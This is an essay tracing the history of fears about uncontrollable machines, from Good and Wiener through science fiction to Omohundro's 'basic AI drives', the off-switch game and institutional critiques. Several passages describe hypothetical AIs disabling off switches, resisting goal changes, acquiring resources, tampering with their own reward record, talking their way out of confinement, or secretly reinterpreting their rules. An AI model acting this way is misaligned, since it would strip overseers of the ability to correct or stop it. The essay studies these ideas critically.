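The condition about docility is hard to satisfy because people would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it, and they could trust that advice only if the machine were already under control or happened to be well disposed. Wiener had argued five years earlier that no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. Good wrote little more about the problem, and spent much of the article on how to build the machine as a network resembling the brain. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to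 lose its job. Good thought the machine would still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

Good was in favour of building the machine. His article opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He cited an estimate that the economist Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might instead cause a loss on the same scale.

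Good later changed his mind. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat reports a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He had come to believe that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

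## How did newspapers and fiction spread the fear?

Most people in the late 1940s learned about computers from newspapers, which often called them electronic brains. The tone was at first more excited than frightened, and the darker stories that followed were mostly about machines taking over or taking jobs. The danger Wiener described, a machine that does harm by following its orders, appeared mainly in fiction.

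### Electronic brains in the news

The Army demonstrated ENIAC to reporters in Philadelphia in February 1946. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, quotes the mathematician Arthur Burks, who told the reporters he was going to add 5,000 numbers together and pressed a button. The machine finished in one second, before they had looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, 10 seconds less than the shell takes to reach its target. The same calculation took a person with a desk calculator three days.

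On 15 February the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin announced that a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" thought faster than Einstein, and the New York Post joked that ENIAC wouldn't look after the baby yet. Newspapers printed photographs in which people looked small among the wires and lights, and Martin thinks the people seemed to be serving the machine. The Los Alamos Times called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" in praise of its speed and accuracy. None of the roughly three dozen headlines Martin reprints warns of danger.

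That October Viscount Mountbatten, the former commander of Allied forces in South-East Asia, gave a speech that newspapers reported around the world. According to Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, he said that engineers were designing machines to exercise "choice and judgement" and even to play "a rather mediocre game of chess". He announced a "revolution of the mind" and called the responsibilities facing scientists formidable. The Washington Post ran the headline "Electronic Brain Virtual Reality, Mountbatten Says", meaning that the brain was almost a reality.

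Some coverage over the next few years was much darker. Oxford University Press quotes newspapers predicting that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Others expected an "aristocracy of super-minds" served by button-pushers. When the National Physical Laboratory displayed a trial version of Turing's computer, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". These phrases are evidence that newspapers printed the fear. But Oxford University Press chose them for an article arguing against alarm about AI and doesn't name the newspapers, so it is hard to tell how typical they were.

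Several scientists tried to calm the fear. Hartree protested to The Times about the term "electronic brain" after the paper printed a report under that name on 1 November 1946. (Martin thinks an article by Hartree prompted the report, but Mountbatten's speech is a more likely cause.) John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told a reporter that the machine freed people from drudgery and did not replace original thinking. He also told a school pupil who had written to him that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". Somebody has to work out which arithmetic it should do, so he thought bigger machines made trained mathematicians more necessary.

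According to a newspaper cutting from November 1946, Turing rejected the idea that a machine could completely replace the human brain, and said that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". These remarks fit badly with everything else he said about machines in those years. The reporter may have confused him with somebody else, perhaps Hartree.

Other scientists and officials encouraged the excitement. Maurice Wilkes, who was building the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, predicted that it might solve "philosophical problems too complicated for the human mind". The British government's press release about Turing's machine called it a "New Automatic Brain". *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, a study of magazine articles from the 1950s to the early 1970s, finds that leading AI researchers helped to spread the belief that computers were thinking machines. Journalists were sometimes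 quite sober. Science News made Hartree's point in the headline *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think* (1949).

Many Americans first saw a computer's judgment on television on the night of the 1952 presidential election, when CBS used a commercial computer called UNIVAC to forecast the result from early returns. It predicted a landslide for Eisenhower, with 438 electoral votes to 93, although pollsters expected a close race. The Independent's *Cleaning up with Univacs* describes how the people running the machine doubted the forecast, withheld the figures and altered the computer's settings to get a more conventional answer. Eisenhower won by 442 to 89. The story made computers look wiser than experts, although one good forecast is weak evidence that they were.

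### What Martin's clippings can show

Martin argues that such headlines shaped what people believed about computers for decades. Her 1995 article on ENIAC adapts part of a broader argument she made in 1993 in "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine". It draws on 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Martin found them in an archive of court documents, including Mauchly's personal papers, from a dispute between two computer companies. She sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs in the headlines. The recurring nouns for ENIAC were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the common attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

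Martin relied on surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 for public opinion. She reports, without giving percentages, that in all of them "a significant number" of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. They agreed, for instance, that computers can think as a human being thinks, or that electronic brains are "kind of strange and frightening".

She also doesn't say how many headlines used each word, so readers can't tell whether "brain" was the usual term or just a common one. She assumes that her clippings, which come from an inventor's papers, are representative, but they may not be. By concentrating on headlines, she gives little weight to cautions in the articles. One New York headline announced an Army "Robot Brain", but the article included a War Department warning that the machine did not replace creative human thinking.

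It is harder to show that the headlines shaped people's beliefs. The first survey came seventeen years after ENIAC's debut, and by then people had also seen films, cartoons and, in many cases, a computer at work. Martin has no survey from before 1946 for comparison. The survey answers resemble the headlines, as they should if she is right, but the same resemblance would appear if journalists and the public had both picked up the idea from older stories such as *Frankenstein*. Martin also cites research in which the press is a contributing cause of people's attitudes, not the main one.

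### Berkeley's "Robot Machine Commission"

Edmund Berkeley, an American actuary who had worked on Harvard's computers during the war, accepted the word "brain" for computers. *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949) explained the new computers to general readers and argued that they think. Nobody knew how the human brain works, so he defined thinking by behaviour, as Wiener and his colleagues had defined purpose. We say that a traveller is thinking when he reads a signpost and chooses a road, and Berkeley argued that a machine does the same sort of thing when it tests whether a number is larger than 3 and picks its next step accordingly.

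Berkeley's last chapter is about how society could control such machines. He retold *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, but doubted that machines would become dangerous "of their own 'free will'". He feared that antisocial people would get hold of the controls. He expected two main harms, physical danger and unemployment, and thought both would be manageable "if men were reasonable". He thought private companies could own most automatic machinery under public regulation, while an international agency inspected the factories that made guided missiles. Because computers help people design weapons, the agency would also inspect the problems people ran on them.

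He then admitted that most people are not reasonable most of the time. He thought ignorance would fade as people learned about the machines, but that prejudice and narrow loyalties were more serious obstacles. He proposed a public body to study the problem and exercise some control, combining an atomic energy commission with, among other things, a "Robot Machine Commission". He couldn't name any existing group with both the power and the vision to do the job.

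Berkeley hardly considered whether a well-meaning owner might give a machine the wrong goal. In an earlier chapter he imagined a computer that finds the best order for a factory's work. He said people could decide what "best" means and set the machine accordingly, just as they set a thermostat to what they call warm. Wiener's warnings begin with the difficulty Berkeley skipped. Unlike a thermostat setting, which is one number, a factory's best schedule depends on wages, safety and many other things its owner may forget to mention.

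He kept worrying about misuse. *On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013) describes how he sold robot kits by post for $20 in the 1950s, hoping to teach people to reason, but feared that others would use robots as superhuman soldiers. In 1972 he told a dinner of the Association for Computing Machinery, which he had helped found, that anyone working on military uses of computers should quit. Grace Hopper, a computing pioneer who had worked with him at Harvard, led a walk-out.

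### Did IBM play down machine intelligence?

There is good evidence that the business-machine industry tried to counter the fear of computers. This is a weaker claim than the story, often repeated in histories of AI, that IBM discouraged talk of intelligent machines because it frightened customers. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s about the fear of computers, which the historian Charles Yood found in IBM's archives in 2000. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. Penn State also reports that the industry ran a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the image of computers as job destroyers.

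The industry had some reassuring figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which reported in 1961 that large computers had affected 2,800 employees at 20 companies and that only nine of them had lost their jobs. Yood thinks the figures are a little misleading, since some firms moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

The industry's campaign to deny that computers destroy jobs doesn't show that IBM told its own staff to deny that computers are intelligent. The most suggestive evidence that it did comes from Arthur Samuel, IBM's expert on machine learning. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune, reports him scoffing at the idea that machines would acquire a will of their own, but there is no sign that the company asked him to say it. He had already said this to Wiener in 1960, and it followed from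 his view of what a program is. He also told Fortune that within about twenty years businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees, which doesn't fit with trying to make computers sound stupid.

Some of IBM's publicity is evidence against this. The company promoted the 1962 draughts match that Samuel's program won. It also helped with *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy in which a computer arrives in a television network's research department and the staff fear for their jobs. In the film, a computer mistakenly dismisses everyone, including the head of the network. An instruction from IBM's managers to its salesmen or researchers would settle the question, but neither Penn State nor Burck mentions one.

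### Fewer rebels, more literal servants

*Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), a survey in Berkeley's magazine Computers and Automation, sorted science-fiction stories about computers by theme. Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics at Ithaca College in New York State, found that machines often turned on their makers in early stories. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", for example, a chess-playing machine strangles its inventor because he has checkmated it. By 1962 this no longer seemed to be a major theme, though Ascher thought the public might still be afraid of machines taking over. She quotes a local newspaper that reassured its readers that "one can always pull out the plug".

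Ascher treated literal obedience as a separate theme. In one story, a programmer leaves a small detail out of the instructions for a railway's computer, and confusion spreads through the whole system. In another, "2066: Election Day", a computer picks the American president by testing candidates for honesty, intelligence and desire for peace. Nobody can tamper with it, but a group of men who understand how it works can fool it into choosing their candidate. Ascher's survey covers computers and mostly leaves out robots. Robots can move about and are better placed to rebel, so the survey probably makes rebellion look rarer in fiction than it was.

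In John W. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine", published under the name Don A. Stuart, a thinking machine has looked after humanity so well that people have become idle and helpless. It leaves the Earth for their own good, and they have to learn to feed themselves again. Campbell soon became editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, where he published Isaac Asimov's robot stories and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands".

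### Asimov's rules and Williamson's guardians

Asimov was tired of stories about robots that turned on their makers, so he gave his robots three built-in laws, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

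In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep out the sun's heat. He doesn't return, and they find him circling the selenium pool and talking nonsense. One of the men gave the order casually, so it has little force, and the manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's self-protection because he was expensive. Danger near the pool makes him turn back when he gets close, and the order draws him in again when he moves away.

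Speedy gets stuck where the push of the danger equals the pull of the order. If the danger pushes him away with a force of 10 at the pool, and the force falls by 1 with each kilometre, an order with a pull of 4 balances it at 6 kilometres. At 8 kilometres the push is only 2, so he advances, and at 3 kilometres it is 7, so he retreats. An urgent order with a pull of 12 would take him all the way to the pool. Each rule is sensible and Speedy is obeying them, but nobody has checked what they do together. Finally, one of the men walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the law against letting people come to harm overrides the other two.

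Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots that protect people too well. Their inventor, Sledge, whose discoveries made a terrible war possible, hopes they will prevent another. He orders them "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The robots arrive in a small American town and offer to do everything. They soon forbid people to drive, cook or use sharp tools, because people could get hurt. People can't easily object, because the robots treat unhappiness as harm too and cure it with brain surgery.

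The robots are coldly rational in that they count only injuries. If a thousand car journeys bring pleasure to a thousand people and injure one, they will forbid all thousand. The order to obey gives people no protection, because the robots put guarding people first. Sledge also designed them so that nobody can change their orders, since he didn't trust other people not to misuse them. He tries to destroy the central machine that controls them and fails. He had built a machine he could not interrupt and given it a purpose that only resembled what he wanted, which is the danger Wiener later warned about.

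In a 1991 interview with the critic Larry McCaffery, more than forty years after he wrote the story, Williamson said the bomb had influenced it. He recalled writing it just after the war, when the bomb had begun to haunt people's imaginations, and said it grew out of a general feeling that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. His notes described the theme as a perfect machine that would prove "perfectly destructive". But he also traced the story's emotional force to his childhood on an isolated ranch, where he felt overprotected by adults he couldn't hate because they loved him.

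In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers run the world's economy. Small errors have begun to appear, such as a steelworks producing too much and a canal falling behind schedule. The world's chief official suspects that opponents of the machines are disobeying them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the computers expected the disobedience and are causing the errors themselves, to move their opponents out of important jobs. They have widened the first law of robotics from protecting a human being to protecting humanity, which lets them do a little harm to individuals for everyone's benefit. They don't tell anyone, because knowing would hurt people's pride.

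This resembles Dubarle's governing machine of 1948, though there is no evidence that Asimov had read him. Calvin thinks the result may be wonderful because it ends war and want, but the official finds it horrible. The computers have obeyed their rule, but nobody gave them permission to reinterpret it, and people can no longer tell whether the new version is good.

### Work, wishes and the 1960s

Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) draws explicitly on Wiener. Vonnegut had worked in public relations at General Electric, where he saw an automatic milling machine. In the novel, machines have replaced nearly everyone except managers and engineers, and the rest can either join the army or do make-work repairing roads. A manager, Paul Proteus, repeats Wiener's argument about the two industrial revolutions to his secretary and tells her that Wiener made it in the 1940s.

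In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, people have plenty to eat but nothing useful to do, because the planners of their automated system measured output and efficiency. The machines do not rebel or misunderstand. A visiting ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, wants to ask the national computer what people are for. Workers eventually revolt and smash the machines, but some almost immediately start repairing a broken drinks machine for pleasure. The novel is more than a complaint about automation, because its characters enjoy machinery and will probably build the same world again.

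In the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), an extinct race left behind an enormous machine that turns thoughts into physical things. Its builders forgot about their own unconscious murderous wishes, which the machine also carried out. A scientist, Morbius, later connects his mind to it, and an invisible monster kills the people who threaten his way of life. The couple in "The Monkey's Paw" leave too much out of their wish, whereas this machine acts on wishes that nobody has expressed. The household robot, Robby, is the safest character in the film because he breaks down when anyone orders him to hurt a person. Goldberg (2026), in *History Lessons from the Future*, draws lessons about AI from the film's "Monsters from the Id" to mark its seventieth anniversary.

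*Dr. Strangelove* (1964) gives an extreme example of a machine's obedience. The Soviet Union has built a "doomsday machine" that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, and that no one can switch off. Herman Kahn had discussed such a device and argued against it. The machine is meant to deter any attack, but a deranged American general sends his bombers before the Soviets have announced it, and it responds exactly as its builders intended. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine*, lists the film alongside heart transplants, colour television and napalm in describing a decade of high hopes and deep fears about technology.

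HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts on board and refuses to let the fifth back in. Stanley Kubrick, who directed both films and took advice from I. J. Good on this one, leaves HAL's reasons unclear. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains that HAL was built to report the truth but had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. It begins to make mistakes under the strain, and turns on the astronauts when they plan to disconnect it. Like Speedy, HAL has conflicting instructions, but a viewer who has only seen the film can easily take it for another rebellious machine that has decided to get rid of people.

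## How did these ideas reach today's AI debate?

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, thought that writers in his genre had been the first to notice that they could not say what would happen once machines were cleverer than people. Vinge (1993) turned this idea into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, and supported it with quotations from I. J. Good and from Ulam's tribute to von Neumann.

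Good's argument is the best-documented route from the mid-century scientists to AI alignment. A different group of critics, mostly outside computing, argued that people should fear governments, armies and companies more than machines. Writers today cite texts from both traditions, but a citation shows only that the writer knew the text. The writer may have met the idea elsewhere, or worked it out independently and found a respected earlier source afterwards.

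### From Good to Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Vinge quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, including the condition that it must be docile. He complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", and argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", a stronger claim than Ulam's recollection supports. Vinge granted, however, that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

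The complaint is fair about Good's 1965 article but not about his other work. Luke Muehlhauser, writing on Less Wrong, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good predicted an "explosion" and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good explained why people could not rely on cutting off the power. The machine might recommend its own operators, choosing older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good proposed an association to study such matters and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

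Vinge argued that locking the machine up would fail too. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have about 2,700 years of thinking time for each of their days, and would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that set him free. Vinge also expected built-in rules like Asimov's to fail, because strict rules would make a machine less capable and people competing with each other would prefer the dangerous version. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

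Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, took up the subject from Vinge. At 18 he sent a mailing list a post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, that opens with a quotation from Vinge (Yudkowsky, 1998). He later placed himself closer to Good. Yudkowsky (2007) names Good and himself as advocates of the "intelligence explosion" and distinguishes it from Vinge's view that nobody can predict what a cleverer mind will do. The institute then described its purpose in Good's words. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's 1965 article and says that the institute exists to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

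Good had not shown that each improvement would help enough with the next to cause an intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) made this its central question. In the slowest case Yudkowsky considers, an AI's gains grow only as the logarithm of the work it puts in. An AI that spends a million units of work on improving itself gains about 13.8 units, and if it adds these to the million and tries again, it gains only about 13.8 more. In the fastest case, it soon surpasses everyone else in ability. Yudkowsky thought a fast rise more likely but didn't expect anyone to be able to calculate it precisely.

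Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford, belonged to the same circle. Muehlhauser traces ideas in both men's published work to the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. They were therefore linked personally, and Bostrom also quotes Good's paragraph in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a much wider public. Writers on AI now rarely leave the paragraph out. Gizmodo calls it a "simple and elegant proof", although Yudkowsky's slowest case shows that it proves nothing by itself.

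Von Neumann's automata are a less likely source. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he said that machines building other machines could become "explosive" above a threshold of complexity, which he had described a year earlier. Muehlhauser thinks this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But complexity is not the same as intelligence, and the lectures did not appear in print until 1966, a year after Good's article.

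### The chess robot that resists its off switch

Von Neumann's theory of choice, known as expected utility, influenced the debate more than his automata did. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig built their standard AI textbook, first published in 1995, around agents that choose the action with the best expected result. They treated expected utility as a way to design programs. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, used it to predict what advanced programs would do, even if no one had designed them to.

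Omohundro openly credited von Neumann. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claims that systems able to improve themselves will converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. He explained the reasoning in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), includes the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will keep driving in circles. If each trip costs $50, he will have spent $150 by the time he is back in Memphis, and he will be no happier than when he left.

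Markets and evolution remove such inconsistencies only when a competitor exploits them. Omohundro thought that an AI able to inspect its own program would look for all of them and remove as many as its resources allowed. It would eventually act like the rational agent of economic theory, maximising expected utility.

Omohundro's main example was an agent of this kind with no goal except winning at chess, which he said would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects to win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years if left running, and that there is an even chance its owners will switch it off tomorrow. Disabling the switch would gain it 5,000 games on average, and its utility gives no weight to its owners' wishes because nobody included them. It also has reason to acquire more computers, copy itself and refuse to let anyone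 change its goal, since each of these would help it win more games.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". On this account, a machine can resist its owners without the will that Samuel said it lacked, because resisting is only a step towards a goal they gave it.

The idea had already appeared in fiction. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads from computer to computer, seeks resources, protects itself and fakes its own death. Omohundro added a general argument for the idea.

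Omohundro admitted some exceptions. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested one of them, that an agent might add revenge to its own goals so that others would fear harming it. This is close to the logic of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* page adds another exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Omohundro dismissed another difficulty too quickly. A chess robot built to maximize the number in its record of wins can do so by writing in a higher number. He said the problem disappears if programmers define the goal as what they actually want to happen in the world, but Wiener had warned that this is hard to do.

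### Does consistency make a machine dangerous?

Omohundro's talk provoked a long and sometimes impolite dispute. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained of hundreds of "vitriolic posts". *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), an academic blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, is critical of the idea, as its title indicates.

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised the most damaging objection, which does not dispute the mathematics. He argued that consistent preferences do not imply goal-seeking of any worrying kind, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches, and stops when someone presses a switch, maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it does this and 0 to every other history. The robot breaks no axiom, and it has no use for money or extra computers. Von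 Neumann's theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish a harmless machine from a dangerous one, just as the manager of the dye works could not use it to decide whether to care about the river.

A supporter of Omohundro can reply that nobody will pay for a twitching robot. Companies want machines that get results, such as profits or new drugs, and staying switched on and having more resources helps with most results. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the danger now comes more from the goals that people choose to build in and less from consistency. In 2021 another researcher, Katja Grace, defended a weaker version of the original claim. She suggested that consistency pushes a system that can revise itself towards pursuing goals, but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

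The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first step in 2023. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that an agent can compare any two prospects, and people who use their theorem often add that an agent who can't will lose money. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Rome at £50,000 to the same job at £49,000, but cannot rank either against a job in Lisbon. It might exchange the higher-paid Rome job for the Lisbon job, and then the Lisbon job for the lower-paid Rome one, ending up with £1,000 less pay. Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It can therefore have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable.

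Thornley hopes to use such gaps for safety by building agents with no preference about how long they stay switched on. Some researchers doubt that the gaps would last, because an agent might do better by settling its preferences in advance.

One can also ask how many goals would favour survival, rather than whether all of them must. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps. Suppose a machine can either be switched off or stay on and choose among 99 other outcomes. If its goal ranks all 100 outcomes at random, being switched off comes first only one time in a hundred, so in the other 99 cases the machine does better to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this sort in 2021.

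The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim using decision theory, also assuming random desires. He found that rational agents would tend to favour keeping their desires, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later. He found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the argument at best weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe.

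Real goals are not random, though, because training shapes them. Training on long, difficult tasks may favour persistence far more than random selection would, while training to accept correction may discourage it. No one can determine from mathematics alone which effect will be stronger.

### Finding Wiener again

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old alarms about new technology, says Wiener's concerns have "no doubt" influenced today's warnings about AI. There are good reasons for doubt. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas about AI risk has no entry for Wiener, and its list of references omits him. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) name Turing, Good and von Neumann among earlier writers on the subject, but not Wiener. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute at the time and had assistants searching for such texts, so if he did not think of Wiener, probably few of his colleagues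 did. (The timeline and the chapter share an author, so they are not really two independent pieces of evidence.)

A Less Wrong contributor who read Wiener's 1960 essay was struck by how much it overlapped with the site's discussions. One of the matching texts was a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky about wishes. In it, a man uses a device that can only make events more or less likely, and asks it to get his mother away from a burning building. The building explodes and throws her clear, killing her. Wiener had used the story of the monkey's paw to make the same point, that a wish can be granted literally in a way the wisher never wanted. Both men drew on stories about genies, which could explain the resemblance even if Yudkowsky had not read Wiener.

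Muehlhauser wrote that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good new idea in the old literature, but found none. Wei Dai, another member of the site, doubted that the history was worth compiling. Muehlhauser replied that it discourages hero worship and shows how often people reach the same conclusions independently. Wiener's case supports the second reason better than Muehlhauser knew. In a 1949 essay for the New York Times, quoted by Pessimists Archive, Wiener warned that machines would do what people actually ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". The newspaper printed none of the essay until 2013, when it ran excerpts, so nobody in the later debate could have learned this from the essay before then.

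Russell gave Wiener his present place in the debate. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he quoted Wiener's 1960 sentence about the purpose people put into a machine and made it the centre of his case against the way researchers, including himself, had defined AI. The sentence gave Russell a precise and respectable statement of the problem. It is less clear that he first learned of the problem from Wiener, since the third edition of his textbook had already described Omohundro's chess program and Yudkowsky's proposals for friendly AI in 2009.

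Russell's solution is a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. He and three colleagues worked out a simple case in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to its owner, who knows which. If the robot acts at once, the plan is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 on average. If it waits and lets the owner switch it off when the plan is bad, the average rises to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. The robot maximises expected utility and still has a reason not to disable the switch, because it can learn from the owner's decision whether the plan is good.

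This is a good reply to Omohundro, but it depends on the robot being unsure of its plan and the owner judging well. A robot that is sure its plan is worth 60 gains nothing by waiting. If the owner presses the switch at random, waiting is worth only 5, and the robot does better by ignoring him. Wiener had suspected that a servant cannot be both intelligent and subservient, and this robot is subservient only as long as it thinks its owner knows better.

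### Blaming the organisation

Wiener had also described armies and corporations as machines made of flesh and blood. Others developed this idea at much greater length, drawing mostly on different sources.

Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, had been writing about machinery since *Technics and Civilization* (1934), long before cybernetics. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970) he argued that the first great machine was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids, a "megamachine" whose parts were tens of thousands of people, each doing one small task on orders from above. He thought modern states had rebuilt it with nuclear weapons and computers. The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul started from Marx. In *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*, he defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute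 efficiency". He included administration and propaganda as well as engines, and argued that technique had begun to determine people's goals, because once a more efficient method exists nobody feels free to refuse it.

Both men described cold rationality at the scale of a whole society, and both claimed too much. A concept that applies equally well to the pharaohs and the Pentagon doesn't explain much about either. People also reject cheap and efficient methods fairly often, as when countries banned child labour.

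Joseph Weizenbaum brought this criticism into computer science. At MIT in 1966, he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. He was shocked when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He was also shocked when some psychiatrists proposed automatic therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers tasks that need wisdom, even if computers can do them.

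His links to the earlier writers are well documented. He cited Wiener's 1960 essay on machines that act faster than people can understand them, and wrote that the possibility Wiener described had become a fact. He also repeated Mumford's remark that it sometimes matters when a scientist says what humanists have been shouting for ages. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and complained that it used computing to support the views of Mumford and Ellul.

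In Weizenbaum's best example, the American military programmed ordinary computers to turn real reports of its secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones. When this came out, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regretted that "we had to become slaves to these damned computers". The computers had done exactly what officers ordered, but the officers could now blame them. Samuel might have enjoyed the example, since he too objected to blaming computers for human failings.

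The historian Paul Edwards describes a similar case in *The Closed World* (1996), his study of computers and American Cold War strategy. From 1967 the Air Force dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Computers in Thailand used their signals to direct bombers at trucks, and the Air Force counted the trucks it destroyed. The North Vietnamese learned to fool the sensors with tricks such as playing recordings of engine noise. In 1971 Senate staff reported that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in a year than the American embassy believed there were in all of North Vietnam. The count kept rising without accurately measuring the trucks destroyed, even though the organisation had many intelligent people who could have checked it.

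The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the same comparison against the alignment researchers. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that destroys civilisation to pick more strawberries, and argued that technology companies already pursue a single goal without caring about the damage. He thought that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". There is no sign that he took the comparison from Wiener.

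Chiang may be right about why some executives find the story of a runaway AI so easy to believe, but that doesn't show the story is false. If companies can do serious harm by chasing one number, even with employees who have consciences and can resign, then a faster machine that has no conscience and can't resign is hardly reassuring. His explanation also doesn't fit Turing or Good, who never worked in Silicon Valley.

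### Where the two criticisms meet

Alignment researchers and critics of institutions both expect harm when a stated measure leaves something out, even if no person or machine is malicious. They differ about whose purpose matters. Alignment research usually asks how to make a machine do what its owner wants, while Mumford or Weizenbaum would ask who gave the owner the right to decide. The river would be just as dirty if the manager of the dye works had a perfectly obedient machine but cared nothing for the village.

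An AI system can be unsafe even when its owner means well. A public hospital with admirable aims, for example, could train a system that learns to pursue something else. Mumford and Ellul do not help with that problem, but they do help explain why the hospital might keep using the system after its own staff have objected.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, try to cover both problems. They argue that the picture of one human and one machine, which Russell had used in 2019, is too simple. In one of their stories, companies adopt software that advises managers, and it works so well that managers let it run their departments. Fully automated companies are quicker and cheaper, so they prefer to trade with each other, and companies that keep human staff fail. Eventually mines, factories and freight firms supply one another in a closed loop that needs no people. Although no single company intended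 this, the loop goes on using up farmland and water, and by then people depend on it too heavily to shut it down.

The story is invented, as Critch and Russell say, and its last steps are the hardest to believe, because governments can seize a mine or cut off its electricity well before the water runs out. Its beginning is more familiar, and Critch and Russell point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes before people intervened. They also compare a future AI industry to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. This comes close to Chiang's argument, but the paper's short history of AI risk names Butler, Čapek, Turing, Wiener and Good, and leaves out the critics of institutions after 1952.

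The two approaches now appear together in teaching. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), the misalignment category includes machines that "work exactly as programmed" but pursue the wrong goal. Grey and Segerie treat concentrated power and mass unemployment as systemic risks, and say that corporate indifference makes every other risk worse. They also reprint the story of the automated companies.

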